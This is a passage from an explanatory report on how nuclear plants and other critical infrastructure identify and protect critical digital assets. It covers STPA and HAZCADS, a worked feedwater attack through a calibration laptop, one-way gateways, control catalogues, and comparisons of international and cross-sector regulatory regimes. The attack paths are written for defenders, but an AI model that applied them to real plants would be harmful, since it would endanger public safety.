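STPA is well suited to analysing attacks because it can identify unsafe commands even when nothing has broken. If someone falsifies the water level reading, the controller may close the valve when it is unsafe to do so, while still working as designed. A conventional analysis that lists broken parts could miss this. However, STPA can produce a very long list of unsafe commands without showing which ones matter most.

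EPRI's Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems (HAZCADS) tries to solve this by connecting STPA to the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts match each unsafe command to an event in the risk model, assume the event happens, and calculate how much the risk of a serious accident rises. The larger the increase, the more protection the system needs. They can then use the Technical Assessment Methodology to decide whether it has enough.

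| Method | Where it starts | What it does best | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Guide 5.96 | Harm to the public or lost physical security | Ruling out attacks that cannot matter | Detailed knowledge of the devices that remain |
| EPRI's methodology | A device and its connections | Finding ways into a device and checking its protection | A judgement of how much the device matters |
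| STPA | Commands and feedback | Finding harm that involves no broken equipment | A way to rank the results |
| HAZCADS | Unsafe commands and the plant's risk model | Ranking systems by their effect on accident risk | A device-level method to choose the protection |

A team could combine these methods. STPA would help most at the facility tier, where the team has to think of accidents that the safety analysis does not cover. EPRI's methodology would help most at the system tier. HAZCADS is harder to assign to a tier because it brings probability into an analysis of deliberate attacks.

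### The dispute over likelihood

Safety engineers judge an accident by how often it is expected to happen and how bad it would be. Suppose a plant loses its main feedwater once every ten years, and its protection system fails to respond to one in 100,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, they should coincide 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001 times a year, or once in a million years.

If an attacker has secretly disabled the protection system, the second number becomes 1, and the accident happens the next time the plant loses feedwater, on average within ten years. If the attacker also controls the feedwater, they can cause the accident at any time. The figure of one in a million years no longer applies, even though the equipment is as reliable as before.

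Hewes's main objection is that safety relies on independent systems being unlikely to fail together, but an adversary "engineers the simultaneous failures that safety assumes will never coincide". Hewes concludes that it is a mistake to put a complex set of dependent systems inside one security perimeter and trust the safety barriers to stop a malicious act.

The usual alternative is to set protection by consequence. According to IAEA (2022), the strength of protection should be directly proportional to the worst that could happen if an attacker compromised a function. The IAEA still considers likelihood, defining risk as a combination of the likelihood of a successful attack and the severity of the result. But it notes that assessments usually rate risks as high, medium or low, and that there is no internationally accepted method for quantifying security risk. It also considers safety analysis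 insufficient for setting security requirements, because such analysis does not cover every way equipment can operate wrongly, notably when someone deliberately causes it to.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the probabilities. A plant cannot give everything the strongest protection, and operators listed far more assets under 73.54 than the NRC expected. A risk model already contains thousands of combinations of failures and shows which ones lead to a serious accident. Analysts using HAZCADS can use this information without guessing how often attacks happen, because the method assumes that the unsafe command occurs.

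The NRC's guide combines the two approaches somewhat awkwardly. It tells operators to determine how likely a scenario is, but also to assume that an attack succeeds once the attacker has access. In practice, operators therefore judge the likelihood of an attack mainly by whether the attacker can gain access. They do not need to estimate whether anyone would try, because the rules require them to defend against the design basis threat however rarely it appears.

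The critics seem to be right about multiplying failure rates, but risk models can still show which combinations of failures are dangerous. Analysts should assume that everything within the attacker's reach fails together. If the same laptop, supplier or network could reach several systems, it would be a mistake to treat only one as compromised and leave the others at their normal failure rates. Some events, such as a storm or a burst pipe, still happen by chance, although a patient attacker can wait for one.

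If an attack can cause harm only when a separate event occurs, the plant has time to discover the attack while the attacker waits. The NRC therefore puts more weight on detection and response for these attacks, and more on robust protection against attacks that could cause harm by themselves.

### The feedwater system in three tiers

The example plant's feedwater system shows how the tiers relate to each other. Suppose an attacker wants the digital controller to close the feedwater valves and deprive the steam generators of water.

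At the facility tier, the team finds that the safety analysis already covers a loss of feedwater. When the water level falls too low, the protection system shuts the reactor down and starts a separate set of auxiliary feedwater pumps to remove the heat the fuel still produces. If both actions work, there is no release. The team also considers an attack that makes the controller supply too much water. This would cool the reactor and could raise its power, much as in the helium example. The protection system would again have to shut the reactor down.

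The analysis cannot end there, because the protection system is digital too. Technicians calibrate its level sensors with the same laptop they use on the feedwater system, so an attacker who controlled the laptop might defeat both. The staff could shut the reactor down and start the pumps by hand, but if every level reading looked normal, they might not know they needed to. The example plant has neither an analog level gauge nor an automatic shutdown with no digital parts. If it had both, and nobody calibrated them with the laptop, the team might be able to stop at this tier.

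At the function tier, the team checks how an attacker could reach the two systems:

| Pathway | Feedwater controller | Protection system |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Restricted to maintenance staff with keys | Restricted to fewer staff, in locked rooms |
| Wired network | Closed by the one-way gateway, once the operator removes the contractor's cable | Closed, with no connection to other networks |
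| Wireless network | Closed by a ban on wireless equipment | Closed by the same ban |
| Portable devices | Open through the calibration laptop | Open through the calibration laptop |

The last row of the table is enough to prevent us from ruling out the scenario, although most of the table looks reassuring. The attacker can use the same device to cause the loss of feedwater and to prevent the response. An attacker who made the learned model on the office network give wrong outputs could also make a pump failure more likely, but would still have to defeat the protection system to cause an accident.

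At the system tier, the team writes out the attack sequence. The attacker compromises the laptop, perhaps through a supplier's software update. A technician then connects the laptop to the feedwater controller and later to the protection system. The attacker's changes stay hidden until the feedwater valves close, and the protection system then fails to respond.

The team next looks for the slowest part of the sequence. Suppose four separate channels measure the water level, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when any two read too low. The attacker has to corrupt three channels, because two healthy ones would be enough to trigger the shutdown. If technicians calibrate one channel a week, the first and third calibrations are two weeks apart.

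The plant can use that time to check the laptop. Comparing its software with a trusted copy every week, using a separate computer, should reveal the change before it reaches the third channel. A monthly check could come too late. Comparing the four channels with one another every day would help less, because it might miss a change that had not yet taken effect. Using a second laptop only for the protection system would make the attack even harder, unless both laptops received the same corrupted update.

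### When attackers have AI

The NRC tells operators to consider "technological trends and ease of access to attack technologies" when they write out an attacker's steps. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the most important of these trends. Current models write and adapt software, explain technical manuals and carry out long series of steps with little supervision. This changes what a team can assume about an attacker's skill, time and costs.

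The assumption about skill matters because a feedwater attack requires someone who can get into the computers and someone who understands steam generators and protection systems well enough to know which changes would cause harm. An assessment team might once have dismissed a small criminal group because it was unlikely to have both kinds of expert. That reason is now weak because an AI model can supply much of the general knowledge. It cannot supply the settings and wiring of a particular plant unless the attacker has obtained the plant's documents, so keeping those documents secret becomes more important.

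Time matters most where the attacker can work over a network. Suppose the operator had left the contractor's cable in place, and an attacker needed ten days to get from the data historian to the feedwater workstation. Staff who reviewed the network records every week would have at least one chance to notice. If an AI system did the same work in six hours, a weekly review would have only about a 4% chance of falling within that time. The attack through the laptop would speed up much less, because the attacker would still have to wait for technicians to calibrate three channels. A team should therefore distinguish delays that come from the attacker's own work from those that come from the plant's routines.

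Attackers can try more things when each attempt takes less effort. A team should therefore be reluctant to rule out an attack sequence on the grounds that it would require months of tedious work or approaching dozens of suppliers to find one with poor security. Publicly known attacks are also a less complete guide when attackers can easily produce new variations.

The first two tiers should hold up better than the third. They already assume that an attacker who gains access will succeed, so extra skill adds little once the attacker is inside. A more capable attacker cannot send traffic backwards through a properly built one-way gateway. But AI could help someone find a forgotten connection or deceive an employee into creating one, and either would undermine the conclusion that a pathway is closed.

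Under 73.110, operators must review their programmes as attackers become more capable. System-tier conclusions that depend on staff noticing an attack in time will probably need more frequent review than before. How much AI-assisted capability an operator must assume depends on the secret details of the design basis threat.

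## Choosing and arranging the defences

Once the team knows the routes into each asset, the operator first arranges the plant's networks so that whole groups of attacks become impossible, then applies security controls to the remaining routes. According to Gross (2024), in *The Voice of the Nuclear Industry*, the American industry's early priorities under the 2009 rule were to isolate plant systems from company networks and to control portable media.

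### Levels and one-way gateways

A defensive architecture divides a plant's networks into levels and sets rules for what may pass between them. Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes five levels. The example plant could use them like this:

| Level | What usually belongs there | At the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security systems | Protection system |
| 3 | Other plant control and data collection | Feedwater controller |
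| 2 | Site networks that engineers use | Data historian |
| 1 | The company's business network | Learned model that predicts pump faults |
| 0 | The internet | Nothing |

Under the guide, data may flow only one way from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, and a computer at a lower level may not start a communication with one at a higher level. Many plans based on NEI 08-09 put the one-way barrier between Levels 3 and 2 and allow a firewall between Levels 4 and 3. An attacker who got into Level 3 at such a plant would have only the firewall left to defeat. The example plant avoids this problem because its protection system has no network connection.

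A firewall is a computer that checks each message against a set of rules before letting it through. It can fail if someone sets the rules wrongly or finds a flaw in its software. A one-way gateway blocks incoming traffic physically. It has a light source on the plant side, a light detector on the office side and an optical fibre between them. With no transmitter on the office side and no receiver on the plant side, an attacker who controlled every office computer still could not send a signal back through it.

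This complicates ordinary communication, because most network software relies on the receiver to confirm that a message has arrived. A computer on the plant side therefore imitates the receiver, and another on the office side rebuilds the data. If a reading is lost in between, the office computer cannot request it again. The sender can repeat each reading or add error-correction data, but the historian may still have gaps.

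The gateway also does not check what leaves the plant. An attacker who had infected a plant computer could send false readings to the historian or copy confidential documents out. Some systems cannot use a gateway. Emergency communication links, for example, have to carry messages in both directions, so the operator must protect them in other ways.

### What the architecture leaves open

Closing the example plant's network to incoming traffic makes the plant more dependent on memory sticks and laptops, because people have to carry in software updates, new settings and calibration data by hand. Equipment vendors who can no longer connect remotely may also send technicians with their own laptops.

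Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, showed what an attacker could do with this route. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control network had no internet connection. It could spread on memory sticks, and investigators think it first infected outside companies that worked with the plant. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings.

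Operators usually require staff to scan portable media at a kiosk, a separate computer with several antivirus programs, before taking the media into the plant. Operators also keep some laptops and memory sticks solely for plant work. Scanning works best against known malicious software and would probably miss a change written for one particular model of feedwater controller.

Suppliers are harder to check because the operator has chosen to trust them. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had inserted malicious code into updates for Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The company had signed the updates digitally, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. A digital signature proves who issued an update and that nobody has altered it since, but the attackers had changed the software before SolarWinds signed it.

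NEI's *Evaluating and Documenting Use of Alternative Cyber Security Controls / Countermeasures* (2018) reproduces the NRC's questions for deciding whether a vendor gives an attacker a pathway into the plant. The pathway is open if the plant installs the vendor's updates without first testing them on a separate system, if the vendor can connect remotely without physical and cyber protection at its own end, or if the operator has skipped any of the purchasing requirements in its plan.

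Testing updates separately is worthwhile, but an attacker can plan for it. If the plant tests each update for two weeks, code that stays inactive for a month will pass. The operator can reduce this risk by installing the update on one redundant channel at a time, more than a month apart, so that a delayed fault shows up while the other channels still run the old version. If a supplier provides a learned model, an attacker could also tamper with its training data.

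### Three ways to deal with a control

For the remaining routes, the operator uses the catalogue of 147 security controls in its plan. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-5061* (2018) puts technical controls in one appendix and operational and management controls in another. It also explains that Regulatory Guide 5.71 builds on a catalogue that the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for federal information systems. A control that suits an office computer may be useless or even harmful on a device that must move a valve within a fraction of a second.

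The plan therefore allows the operator to apply each control, use an alternative that counters the same threat, or omit the control after showing that the threat does not exist for that asset. Any of these responses is possible for protection against malicious code, which appears in both catalogues.

The calibration laptop runs an ordinary operating system, so the operator installs antivirus software and scans the laptop before each use. Technicians bring in antivirus updates on media they have checked.

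The feedwater controller cannot run antivirus software, and a scan might delay its commands, so the operator needs another way to keep malicious code out and reveal any that gets in. To help keep it out, the operator could add a physical switch that blocks changes to the program during normal operation, and scan any laptop before each connection to the controller. Regularly comparing the controller's program with a trusted copy could reveal code that got past these measures. A locked cabinet would not be enough, because a technician with a key could still connect an infected laptop.

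A control can be left out if it would serve no purpose. For example, a simple digital display has no data port and keeps its program in memory that cannot be rewritten. Malicious code cannot enter it after manufacture, so it does not need antivirus protection. Purchasing controls still apply, because the factory could have installed malicious code.

The third response requires the strongest evidence. Under the institute's text, the device must lack the capability an attacker would use, and a compromise must be unable to introduce it. Suppose a controller contains a radio that the operator has switched off in software. The NRC asks only whether the device has an "enabled" wireless adapter, so the answer is no. But an attacker who got in through the laptop might switch the radio on. The operator would have to remove the radio, keep the wireless controls, or use an alternative to them.

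The institute wrote this guidance because inspectors found in 2017 and 2018 that some operators had not documented their alternatives well enough for an independent reviewer to conclude that they countered the original threat. In these cases, inspectors could not easily tell whether the asset was poorly protected or the paperwork was incomplete. The institute submitted the guidance to the NRC for endorsement in December 2018.

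Operators and inspectors still disagree about how fully operators must apply each control. The NRC Office of the Inspector General counted 339 deficiencies between January 2022 and September 2025, spread over 73 controls, or about half the catalogue. The count does not show how many would have helped an attacker. Some operators blamed unclear guidance and inspectors who interpreted the controls in their own ways. The auditors largely agreed. They found that neither catalogue explains how much is required for each control, and recommended that the NRC issue guidance on this.

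### A shorter catalogue

In June 2026, the NRC proposed a smaller catalogue of controls in draft Revision 2 of Regulatory Guide 5.71, which appears in its *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026). The NRC says the draft cuts about 19% of the controls by "focusing on safety and security over general cybersecurity hygiene". If that means 19% of the present 147, about 28 controls would go and 119 would remain. Operators could also take credit for good practices they already use that are not in the guide.

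The best argument for the cut is that dropping a control of little value to safety saves work on hundreds of assets. Skilled people could use that time to look for forgotten cables or check the calibration laptop. The NRC can also use years of inspection results that it did not have when it adapted a federal catalogue for reactors.

"Hygiene" includes routine work that stops real attacks. The Slammer worm that reached Davis-Besse used a flaw for which Microsoft had issued a fix six months earlier, so prompt updating would have stopped it even after it got past the firewall. Controls that look redundant can be valuable when another defence fails. Giving credit for practices outside the guide could also cause more arguments during inspections, since operators and inspectors already disagree about the practices the guide describes.

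The NRC's summary of the change does not list the controls it would drop, and readers can learn little about the risk from the percentage alone. Dropping a control is reasonable if another control protects against the same attack without relying on the same equipment or people. It would help if the NRC published, for each control it removed, whether a remaining control meets both conditions.

The cut would have little immediate effect on operating reactors, because nearly all of them follow the NEI 08-09 template instead. Its next edition matters more for them.

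The institute presented its project plan for that edition, Revision 7, to the NRC in October 2022 (NRC, *Public Meeting Schedule*, 2022). The NRC was still giving feedback on the proposed changes in February 2025 (NRC, *Public Meeting Schedule*, 2025). InfraShield (2026), a company that advises nuclear operators on cybersecurity, reports that the NRC has now approved Revision 7 for operators that choose to adopt it. The revision clarifies what the NRC expects on wireless equipment, layered defences and the handling of newly discovered software flaws.

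Adoption has only begun. At an industry workshop in 2026, staff from the companies that run Salem, Hope Creek and Prairie Island described their experience as early adopters. They expected savings from better software, from building cybersecurity into engineering and purchasing, and from "aggressively trimming" their lists of critical assets. Trimming makes sense if earlier teams listed pagers and calculators out of caution, but it is riskier if a plant starts with a savings target and then looks for assets to remove. Each operator must still show that the changes do not make its approved plan less effective.

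### Security by design

Much of the work on alternatives is needed because operators buy equipment before thinking about its security. *Cybersecurity Audits Alongside a Digital Instrumentation and Controls Licensing Review* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) recommends security by design, which means considering cybersecurity at every stage from the first specification to retirement. An operator that waits until a system is finished may have to add external protection or more procedures. In the worst case, it has to redesign the system and ask the NRC to review the safety case again.

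Suppose the example plant replaces its protection system. Before choosing a supplier, the operator could ask for processors that have no radio and can be reprogrammed only after someone turns a physical key. It could then leave out some wireless security controls for those processors, because an attacker would have no radio to switch on. If it bought processors with built-in radios, it might have to keep extra protection in place for decades.

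American regulation makes this harder by separating safety review from cybersecurity inspection. The NRC's safety reviewers examine a major digital upgrade before installation, as a change to the plant's licence. Its cybersecurity inspectors normally examine the system afterwards. A design can therefore pass the safety review and still conflict with the operator's cybersecurity plan. Lee and colleagues add that the catalogues do not list controls in the order designers need them.

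The two reviews used to overlap more. In 2006 the NRC added cybersecurity guidance for each stage of development to Regulatory Guide 1.152, its guide to computers in safety systems. The 2009 rule and Regulatory Guide 5.71 then covered the same topics more broadly, so the NRC removed the duplicate guidance from Regulatory Guide 1.152 in 2011. Safety reviewers still check that developers keep out unwanted code and prevent accidental access, but they need not consider deliberate attacks. This simplified the guidance but delayed the security questions until changes are expensive.

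Lee and colleagues suggest bringing the two together again by auditing cybersecurity during the safety review. Their paper is research, not NRC policy. The June 2026 proposal would go further by requiring applicants for new plants under Parts 50 and 52 to consider safety and security together during design. Part 53 already has a similar requirement.

### When the perimeter has to open

The defensive architecture works best when a plant has a clear inside and outside, and little needs to come in. Some new reactor designs would have few staff on site and rely on people or computers elsewhere. NRC's *Cybersecurity of Digital I&C Systems* says that as reactors adopt remote and autonomous monitoring, drones and robots, the present perimeter-based model "will not work". NRC staff wrote more cautiously in *Cybersecurity Enhancements* that remote access and autonomous operation "could jeopardize"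 the model.

The more cautious wording seems right, because these technologies do not all need the same kind of connection. Remote monitoring only requires data to leave the plant, so a one-way gateway can support it, but remote control requires commands to come in. Cloud services, which run on another company's computers, could involve either. A plant could send vibration readings through its gateway for analysis in the cloud without opening a network path back. But the NRC's staff expect that operators may also want to manage critical digital assets through the cloud. The plant's security would then also depend on the cloud company's employees, software and suppliers.

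Wireless equipment gives an attacker a way around the gateway, because its signals travel outside the wired network. InfraShield cites a 2024 NRC analysis of how wireless links could weaken a plant's layered defences, and notes that confining the signals is hard without also blocking communications the staff need. Interference or false data could also affect how staff monitor safety systems. Even so, the industry is considering removing the restrictions in its cybersecurity plans that keep wireless technology away from those systems.

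The Wolf Creek plant in Kansas shows why operators are interested in wireless sensors. Its staff have to check about 170 places in the piping for pockets of gas, which can stop a pump from working properly. This takes roughly 200 climbs a year, some on ladders 24 feet (7 metres) high. The operator began by using wireless ultrasonic sensors at 50 of these places, and concluded that the sensors were not critical digital assets. The sensors improve safety by reducing climbs and time near radioactive equipment. But if staff relied entirely on them, an attacker could hide a pocket of gas by falsifying a reading. Regular manual checks at a few locations would make the sensors' classification easier to defend.

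The NRC is studying zero-trust architecture as a possible answer. In a perimeter model, computers inside a protected network tend to trust one another. A zero-trust system checks every request, including who is making it, from which device, and whether that person is allowed to make it. In the example plant, the contractor's cable connects the historian to the feedwater workstation. In a perimeter model, an attacker who reached the workstation through that cable might be able to send commands to the controller. A zero-trust system should refuse the historian's request to log in to the workstation, because the historian's function doesn't require that access.

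Zero trust could replace the assumption that everything within a level is safe and give plants a better way to manage wireless devices and remote users. The NRC published three research reports on it between 2023 and 2025, but in January 2026 its research office was still examining whether zero trust could replace the current defensive architecture.

Zero trust probably could not replace the one-way gateway at existing plants. It relies on software to make the right decision every time, whereas the gateway has no return path for an attacker to use. Many older controllers cannot prove their identity or check that of a user or another device. The plant also has to keep working if the computer that approves requests breaks down, and a protection system cannot wait for permission to shut the reactor down. Zero trust might not stop the laptop attack either, because the technician, the laptop and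 the job are all approved. To stop it, the checks would have to detect that someone had altered the laptop's software.

An existing plant could get much of the benefit by keeping its gateway and using zero trust behind it where its equipment allows. A reactor that takes commands from a distant control room does not have that option. Its designers would need to make sure that a false command could not cause a dangerous release even if it passed every check, for example by physically limiting how far or how fast the equipment can move.

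## How other countries and other sectors set the same task

Regulators in other countries and industries also expect operators to identify and protect important computers, but the same workstation can need strict protection in one industry and very little in another. The rules differ on what the operator must list, how it grades the consequences of an attack, whether it must analyse attack paths, and who checks the work.

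### Nuclear plants outside the United States

The IAEA cannot enforce its security guidance, but many countries base their own rules on it. The guidance recommends protecting computers used for physical protection, nuclear safety, and nuclear material accounting and control. *Computer Security of Instrumentation and Control Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (NSS 33-T) applies this recommendation to control systems, and a companion guide, NSS 17-T, covers the whole facility.

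In NSS 17-T, IAEA's *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), the operator lists functions before equipment. It writes down everything the plant has to do, such as removing heat or detecting intruders, whether the equipment is digital or analog. The operator then ranks the functions by the worst that could happen if an attacker compromised them, and gives each one a security level. An annex offers these criteria for a power plant's digital systems:

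- Level 1: a compromise could expose people outside the site to radiation.
- Level 2: it could degrade emergency management, safety in normal operation, the main nuclear process or physical protection.
- Level 3: it could have other major effects, such as lost power generation.
- Level 4: it could affect the plant's performance only in the longer term.
- Level 5: it would affect neither safety nor performance.

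Level 1 is the strictest, whereas in the American defensive architecture higher numbers mean stricter protection. Levels 1 to 3 contain the "sensitive digital assets", which are roughly equivalent to American critical digital assets.

The IAEA also expects operators to analyse attacks. They should assume a likelihood of 1 for any scenario that could end in an unacceptable release or the theft of nuclear material. They can then use attack trees, which map the possible routes to a target, along with tabletop exercises and penetration tests. The scenarios used to check the defences must differ from those used to design them, since otherwise operators would test the plant only against attacks they had already thought of. In one of the agency's examples, a facility sells an old control system without wiping it, and the buyer finds network diagrams and passwords on it.

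The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes technical standards that companies can put into contracts. IEC 62645 (second edition, 2019) sorts a nuclear plant's control and electrical systems into three "security degrees", with S1 the strictest. IEC 63096, published in 2020, is a matching catalogue of controls, organised by security degree and by stage of a system's life, so a company developing a controller and a plant maintaining one can each find the controls that apply to them. Lee and colleagues found that the American catalogues lack this kind of ordering. Two NRC staff members, Rivera and Garcia, write in *NRC Regulatory Efforts for Cybersecurity of Small Modular Reactors* that the NRC has used both bodies' work for its newer, consequence-based approach.

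Canada's standard, CSA N290.7, was first published in 2014, with a second edition in 2021. Under it, operators identify "cyber essential assets" and protect them according to their importance. The CSA Group, a standards organisation, writes the standard, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission makes it binding by including it in a plant's licensing basis. The commission's inspectors then check compliance. A new edition therefore does not change an operator's duties until the commission applies it to that operator.

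The United Kingdom leaves more decisions to the operator. In March 2017 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) began to replace prescriptive regulation, which specifies security measures, with outcome-based regulation, which specifies what those measures must achieve. ONR's *Guide for smaller dutyholders to the application of the Security Assessment Principles* says the new approach makes clear that operators are responsible for security. ONR (2023) calls it the world's first framework of its kind for nuclear security.

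ONR's *Security Assessment Principles* (2022) tells operators to characterise their safety computers, security systems, nuclear material accounting systems, process controls and any other relevant technology. Operators must also protect sensitive nuclear information, so many office computers are covered too. The scales for grading these assets are in annexes that ONR does not publish, so an outsider cannot work out how strictly a British plant must protect a particular device.

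Inspectors using ONR's guide *Effective cyber and information risk management* (2024) look for an up-to-date list of assets with suitable owners, and for an assessment that considers threats, weaknesses, and the risk both with and without existing controls. They also ask whether the people responsible for cyber risk have conflicting objectives, such as controlling costs. The guide does not prescribe a method of analysis. An operator may propose an unusual approach, but ONR may then examine it in greater depth. According to its *Corporate Plan 2026-27*, ONR still approves the industry's security arrangements, including those for digital technology.

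### Power grids, factories and essential services

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cyber Security Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Power Reactors* contrasts the agency's aim of preventing radiological sabotage with NERC's aim of keeping the grid running.

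A power company decides what to protect under CIP-002. It first identifies devices whose loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and it may not count on backups to make up for them. It then sorts its systems by impact:

- High impact is for systems at large control centres.
- Medium impact includes systems at major substations, and shared systems at a power station that could take out 1,500 megawatts or more.
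- Low impact is for everything else that meets the first test.

The company must identify the sites that contain low-impact systems, but it does not have to list the systems themselves. For the other two categories, it must assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, but it does not have to trace a complete attack from entry to blackout. Regional organisations audit the results under NERC's oversight.

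Companies can change a control system's impact category by changing the plant's design. A control system shared by two 1,000-megawatt units is medium impact, but if each unit has its own, both systems are low impact. Separation helps because an attacker who takes over one system can cut only 1,000 megawatts from the grid. But a supplier's infected update could still reach both units, which now have weaker security requirements.

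Small sites can also matter when many are attacked together. On 29 December 2025, attackers broke into more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and disrupted the grid operator's communications with them, although the farms kept generating. NERC has been tightening its rules for small sites. Since 1 April 2026, a new version of CIP-003 has required companies to control vendors' remote access to low-impact systems. In September 2025, federal regulators proposed approving a further version aimed at coordinated attacks.

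IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems in general. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The owner divides a system into zones, which group equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. It then assesses the risk to each zone and sets a target security level:

1. protection against accidental or casual misuse;
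2. protection against deliberate attackers with simple means and general skills;
3. protection against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems;
4. protection against similar attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation.

The target level can differ between kinds of protection. A water level reading might need level 3 protection against alteration but only level 1 against disclosure.

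The European Union's NIS2 directive regulates organisations instead of classifying their devices. It covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport and drinking water, and applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations. They must manage risks to the systems they use for their work, with measures such as backups, incident handling and supply-chain security, and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. National authorities inspect "essential" organisations proactively and generally examine "important" ones only after signs of a problem. NIS2 covers companies that generate nuclear electricity, but governments can treat some of their activities separately for national security reasons.

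EU governments had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not reported doing so in full. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the rules.

### Pipelines and water in the United States

In May 2021 criminals encrypted computers on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. They got in through an old remote-access account that required only a password. The company shut the pipeline for about five days, even though the attackers had not taken over its controls.

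The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is also responsible for pipeline security, responded with emergency directives. In July 2021 it ordered specific measures with fixed deadlines. Operators complained that some were unsuitable for control systems, and a year later TSA replaced them with required outcomes. For example, a pipeline must be able to keep operating if an attacker compromises its office network. Each operator proposes how to achieve the outcomes, and TSA approves the plan and inspects the work. In November 2024 the agency proposed permanent rules to replace the directives.

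TSA's definition of a critical system covers any computer whose compromise could disrupt operations, which can include an office computer. This makes sense after the Colonial Pipeline attack, in which the loss of business systems led the company to stop the flow. A team that began its assessment with valves and pumps might have missed those systems.

Water companies face much lighter rules. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including automated ones, every five years. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so, but need not submit the assessment. In the current round, the deadline for the smallest of these systems was June 2026. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after three states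 and two industry groups challenged it in court.

The regimes with the clearest contrasts compare as follows:

| Regime | What the operator lists | How it grades consequences | Attack paths | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA guides | Plant functions, then digital assets | Five levels, by worst harm | Analysed with scenarios | National regulator |
| UK nuclear | Technology and sensitive information | By required outcome, on unpublished scales | Risk assessment, by a method the operator chooses | ONR |
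| NERC CIP | High- and medium-impact systems, and sites with low-impact ones | Three categories with fixed thresholds | Vulnerability assessments only | Regional auditors |
| IEC 62443 | Zones, conduits and their contents | In a risk assessment that sets the target level | Threats to each zone | The owner, a customer or a certifier |
| NIS2 | No standard list of devices | In proportion to the risk | No set method | National authorities |
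| US pipelines | Critical computer systems | By disruption to operations | Tests and design reviews | TSA |

### One workstation under three regimes

Engineers at the example plant use a workstation to change the feedwater controller's settings. The plant's assumed output is 1,100 megawatts. NERC's standards do not apply to equipment under the NRC's cybersecurity rule, so for the comparison with NERC's standards, the same workstation is in a gas-fired power station of the same size.

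| Regime | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA's NSS 17-T | Level 3 of 5 (1 is strictest) | Harm to the plant and the public |
| NERC CIP-002 | Low impact | Effect on the grid |
| IEC 62443 | Level 3 of 4 (4 is strictest) | The attackers the owner needs to resist |

The IAEA result follows a worked example that places balance-of-plant controls at Level 3. This result is debatable, because feedwater could also count as part of the main nuclear process, which would put the workstation at Level 2. However feedwater is classified, the workstation would be at Level 2 if it also controlled a Level 2 system, because a workstation takes the strictest level of anything it controls.

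The NERC result is simpler because 1,100 megawatts is below the 1,500-megawatt threshold. The IEC 62443 result depends on the owner's risk assessment, and here the owner has decided that the workstation should resist attackers who understand control systems.

The three results would also change for different reasons. If the gas station added a second 1,100-megawatt unit and ran both from this workstation, the workstation would become medium impact under CIP-002. If a better-resourced group began attacking power stations, the owner might raise the IEC 62443 target to level 4. Neither event alone would change the workstation's place on the IAEA's scale.

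The two "Level 3" results are easy to confuse. The IAEA's Level 3 is in the middle of its scale, while the IEC's is the second strictest. The feedwater controls are also on Level 3 of the American defensive architecture, where the number describes a position in the network. A buyer who sees "security level 3" in a supplier's brochure needs to know which scale it refers to.

### Lists or outcomes

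A fixed list or threshold makes it easy for companies to see what they must do and for auditors to treat them alike. In January 2019 NERC sought approval for a $10 million penalty against a group of power companies for 127 violations of the CIP standards. The requirements were specific enough for NERC to count the violations exactly. But it rated only 13 of them as serious, so the total alone is a poor measure of the danger, as is the count of hundreds of deficiencies at American reactors.

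Lists also go out of date, and they suit some sites better than others. TSA changed its approach within a year because a single set of instructions did not fit every pipeline. Outcome-based rules can cover a reactor, a waste store and a fuel factory without a separate list for each. But they depend more than lists do on the skill of the operator and the regulator, and on the regulator's willingness to act when the operator does not meet them.

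Sellafield, in north-west England, manages more radioactive waste than any other nuclear facility in the world. In October 2024 a court fined its operator £332,500 for security failings between 2019 and 2023, according to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* (2024). The company had pleaded guilty to three offences: failing to adequately protect sensitive nuclear information on its network, missing annual security checks of its operational technology by authorised testers, and later missing such checks of its office technology. NucNet reported that 75% of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack.

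ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. However, one of its inspectors had noted in 2023 that a ransomware attack could affect work to reduce the site's most serious hazards, and that recovering normal computer operations could take up to 18 months.

All three offences were breaches of the company's own approved plan. Two of them were failures to arrange an annual check, which is a highly prescriptive requirement. An outcome-based regulator can therefore still enforce precise duties once an operator has put them in its plan.

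Enforcement was slow. Sellafield had missed the check of its operational technology by March 2021, more than three years before the fine. ONR said the company had known about its failings for a considerable time and had not responded effectively to the regulator's interventions. The research institute Chatham House cited Sellafield in a report warning that nuclear licensing systems often tolerate long periods of risky practice, according to *The nuclear industry is weak on cyber security* by the campaign group Salisbury CND. ONR's annual report for 2025/26 shows some progress. ONR reduced its attention to Sellafield's cybersecurity from "significantly enhanced" to "enhanced", which is still above routine.

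Like Sellafield, EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, fell short on cybersecurity. ONR placed the company under significantly enhanced attention because it had not provided a "comprehensive and fully resourced" plan to improve, according to Silicon UK's *UK Cites Nuclear Plant Operator Over Cybersecurity Strategy*. These cases do not show whether British plants are less secure than American ones, and nobody has published a comparison using the same tests.

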